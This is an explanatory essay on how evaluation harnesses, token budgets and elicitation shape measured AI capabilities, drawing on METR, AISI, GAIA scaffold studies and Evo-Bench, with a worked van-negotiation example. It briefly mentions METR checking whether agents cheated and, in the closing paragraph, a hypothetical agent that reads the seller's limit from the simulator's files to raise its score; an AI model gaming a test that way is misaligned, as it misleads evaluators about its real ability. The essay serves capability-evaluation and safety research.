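One argument against separating the model's contribution from the harness's is that we don't make this separation when we test people. An accountant may use a spreadsheet in a job test, and nobody subtracts the spreadsheet's contribution. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, takes a similar approach in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates regularly. It rates a task's difficulty by how long human experts take to complete it, and those experts generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.

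Deployed agents always have a harness, so a score measured without one describes a situation that no customer will encounter. Even a bare run uses some harness, possibly a bad one. In February, METR (2026) found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. It noticed this by reading the records of surprising failures, and it rescored the runs. Without that check, METR would have mistaken a formatting problem for a lack of ability.

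One argument against counting the harness is that a score earned with strategic information it supplies doesn't predict performance where nobody has prepared that information. An employer may let an accountant use a spreadsheet but won't fill in the answers. Online poker players can expect their tracking software to work at the next table, but an agent that moves to a new task may lack the statistics its harness computed for it.

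### A negotiator that knows the other side's limit

Suppose a test has an agent buy a used van that is worth $10,000 to the agent. The seller's reservation price, the lowest price it would accept, is equally likely to be anything from $6,000 to $10,000. The agent makes one offer, and the seller accepts any offer at or above the reservation price.

If the harness prints the reservation price, the agent can offer exactly that and gain $2,000 on average. Otherwise, an offer of p dollars gains on average

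(10,000 − p) × (p − 6,000) / 4,000.

The first factor is the gain if the seller accepts, and the rest is the chance of acceptance. The best offer is $8,000, which the seller accepts half the time.

| How the agent chooses its offer | Does it need the reservation price? | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the reservation price | Yes | $2,000 |
| Always offer $8,000 | No | $1,000 |
| Always offer $9,000 | No | $750 |
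| Pick at random between $6,000 and $10,000 | No | $667 |

When the prompt includes the seller's reservation price, a one-line program does as well as any negotiator could, so the test can't measure negotiating skill. The score is also twice what the best possible player could earn without the price. In a longer negotiation, the agent could learn about the seller's limit from the seller's counteroffers, and printing the price would make that unnecessary too.

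The comparison with human testing is valid for some buyers. A purchasing department that has a supplier's cost records can give its agent a good estimate of the limit, just as it would give one to an employee, so a test with the estimate in the prompt is the right one for that department. A buyer without such records would expect far too much of its agent if it relied on the same score.

The worry about formatting justifies providing a clear form for making offers, but the form doesn't have to include the seller's limit. A researcher comparing models should therefore keep the form and remove the limit. A risk assessor worried about fraud would ask whether a criminal could learn a victim's limit, perhaps from stolen emails, and test the agent with and without that information.

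### How much ability a weak harness can hide

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a simple setup and its score with strong elicitation. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in the paper's simple harness and 62.2% in the best public harness known to use the same model.

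The best harnesses usually spent more computation on each task and gave the model more tools. They also often included knowledge about the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug and writing tests. A capable user could have supplied such general advice. A risk assessor at the time should have used the higher scores from these harnesses. Those scores would have been a poor basis for comparing models, because the public harnesses almost always differed from one result to the next. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made one forecast using only their own harness and another that included the public results.

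That gap has since closed. On the hardest tasks in the same benchmark, Liu and Han found that more elaborate harnesses gave Claude Opus 5.5 no visible advantage. But large gaps still appear elsewhere. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One harness was a simple loop of reasoning and action. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The third made the model write a plan before using any tools. Starace planned three attempts per question with each model and harness, and completed 5,907 of the 6,255 runs.

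A fault in the connection to Anthropic's models spoiled some runs, so Starace calculated the results with and without them. The gaps between the best and worst harness on the harder questions were as follows.

| Model | Faulty runs count as failures | Faulty runs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 points |
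| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

The gap is 28 points, from 56% in the simple loop to 84% with the planner, actor and rater. It could be too large if the fault occurred mostly on difficult questions, since leaving those out would make the more elaborate harness look better than it is.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. The result for Opus contradicts this, but the result for GPT-5.5 doesn't, so the size of the gap may depend more on model family than on ability.

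It isn't clear that planning or reviewing caused the gaps. The simple loop gave the model a web browser to operate, while the other two harnesses gave it a search tool and a text editor. Those two harnesses had similar estimated effects on Opus, so the difference in tools could explain much of Opus's 28-point gap. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A harness that makes the model write a plan may partly replace the thinking the model would normally do. If so, the gaps would be smaller in ordinary use.

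For a buyer, the differences in cost are at least as striking. On the harder questions, Gemini with a written plan got 86% right at $0.23 per correct answer, while Sonnet in the harness with a planner, actor and rater cost $1.20 per correct answer.

### How METR and the UK AI Security Institute choose harnesses

METR reports its main results as time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert takes on tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Before measuring it, METR tries the model on a small development set of tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set and checks whether the agent cheated or ran short of tokens.

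This procedure suits a risk assessor, because each model gets a harness that works for it, and the separate test set makes it harder to build the answers into the harness. It is less suitable for comparing models, since two models' time horizons may come from different harnesses.

METR's February comparison tested both Claude Code and Codex, although *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical blog post, faults METR for not testing them and credits such harnesses with much of the practical progress of 2025. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in its own simple loop, then recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of them. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's more elaborate harness in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

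METR's explanation is that companies design products like Claude Code and Codex for people who check in on the work, whereas its own tests run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more for a user who wasn't there. When METR gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, the preliminary result barely changed.

In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks researchers to start from a suitable baseline, run a pilot, avoid leaking test material, fix obvious failures and try prompting techniques that might help. Researchers also record the attempts that didn't work, so colleagues don't repeat them. AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, because a lone amateur can't build the same harness or pay for as much computation as an organised group.

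AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million per task lengthened the frontier time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, from roughly 2 hours to 14 on narrow cybersecurity tasks. The larger budget also made the past year's trend about 60% steeper. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and reports how performance changes between them. On HealthBench, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

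In a July note, METR (2026) similarly advises that a raw score is enough if spending more barely changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to account for spending. Some changes of setup matter less. In January, METR (2026) reported that its long-run estimate of the doubling time stayed at 196 days after it adopted a larger task set and new evaluation software, although the comparison reused the old results for the three earliest models.

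Strong elicitation doesn't help much if the tasks are too easy. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the tasks weren't hard enough to provide one. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran only a few tests of its own. Anthropic's staff may be better than outsiders at eliciting their own model's full abilities, but readers need to know which harnesses produced those scores.

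### Two opposite errors in safety decisions

An evaluator can credit a model with strategic ability that the harness supplied. In a hacking test, for example, the harness might tell the model which function contains the weakness. If the model then breaks in, the evaluator may conclude that the model can find weaknesses by itself. A government might then restrict the model for an ability it lacks, or a company might rely on the model to find weaknesses in its own software and miss most of them.

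A risk assessor should count a score earned with strategic help if a capable user could get the same help. A realistic test should therefore include a published rulebook, which anyone can use, but not the location of a planted bug, which only the test's designers know. A harness-only run shows how much the model adds to the danger. For example, keeping GPT-5.5 away from someone who already had PokerSkill's rules would worsen that person's results by only about 75 mbb/hand.

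The opposite error is to judge a model harmless because its harness was weak or its token limit too low. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. None of the models AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could complete it. In his conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argues that companies' safety frameworks should account for realistic use with large amounts of computation.

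When a developer is deciding whether to release a model, underestimating it is usually the worse error, especially if anyone can download the model, because the developer can't take it back when someone builds a better harness. Where people plan to rely on a model for protection, overestimating it can be just as dangerous. An evaluator can guard against both errors by separating results that use help users could realistically obtain from results that use information only the evaluator has. ARC Prize's two test conditions for ARC-AGI-3 similarly separate results from different setups.

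### Models that improve their own harness

The division between model and harness is harder to draw when a model writes the harness. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model can do this. One model rewrites a harness, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses it to do the tasks. The starting harness offers only a command line and a way to submit an answer. The rewriting model has up to 20 rounds and 48 hours, and can see the scores and records from 160 practice tasks. Huang and colleagues then freeze the harness and test it on 448 new tasks.

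| Harness used by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Web search and hard questions | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Rewritten by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Built by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol raised DeepSeek's score by 16.6 points, nearly to the level of the human-built harnesses. Search, which makes up 40% of the overall score, accounted for about 13 of those points. The starting harness had no search tool and Sol wrote one, a useful but fairly obvious improvement.

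Huang and colleagues also emphasise that Sol's harness beat the human-built one on general tasks, but it led by only two of 64 tasks in a single run. The choice of tasks may also have favoured some models. They kept tasks on which better harnesses improved results, and judged this using harnesses written by Sol, Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The first three then took the top three places in the ranking. Those models may be the best at writing harnesses, but the selected tasks may also be ones that benefit from the kinds of improvements they tend to make.

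DeepSeek deserves no credit for the 16.6 points, because it was the same model throughout. Sol deserves only some of the credit, because it worked inside its own fixed harness, which supplied ready-made skills for analysing records and tracking experiments. Running Sol in a plainer harness would show how much those skills contributed.

In another experiment, GLM-5.2 improved a harness for itself and raised its overall score from 38.0 to 48.4. When Qwen3.7-Max rewrote the harness for GLM-5.2 instead, the overall score rose to 42.7, but the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9. An automatically written harness can therefore hide ability as well as bring it out. Huang and colleagues describe such harnesses as transferable between models, but they appear to have repeated the rewriting for each model. Testing transfer would require moving a finished harness to another model unchanged.

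For a buyer, a harness written by a model differs from any other only in the cost of producing it. Sol's rewriting cost more than $500 per run, while GLM-5.2's cost less than $40. A risk assessor has more reason to worry, because a user who can't build a good harness may be able to have the model build one. A test in a fixed, simple harness could greatly underestimate what that user could achieve. The user would still need something like the 160 scored practice tasks, which may be hard to get for a real attack.

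A researcher can reasonably count a harness as the model's own work if every model starts from the same code, with the same budget and practice tasks, and the final test uses new tasks. The source of the information still matters. In the van example, if a negotiating agent wrote a program that estimated sellers' limits from their past counteroffers, the model would deserve credit for any improvement that followed. If the program instead read the reservation price from the simulator's files, the higher score would be no better evidence of negotiating skill than if the harness had printed the price.
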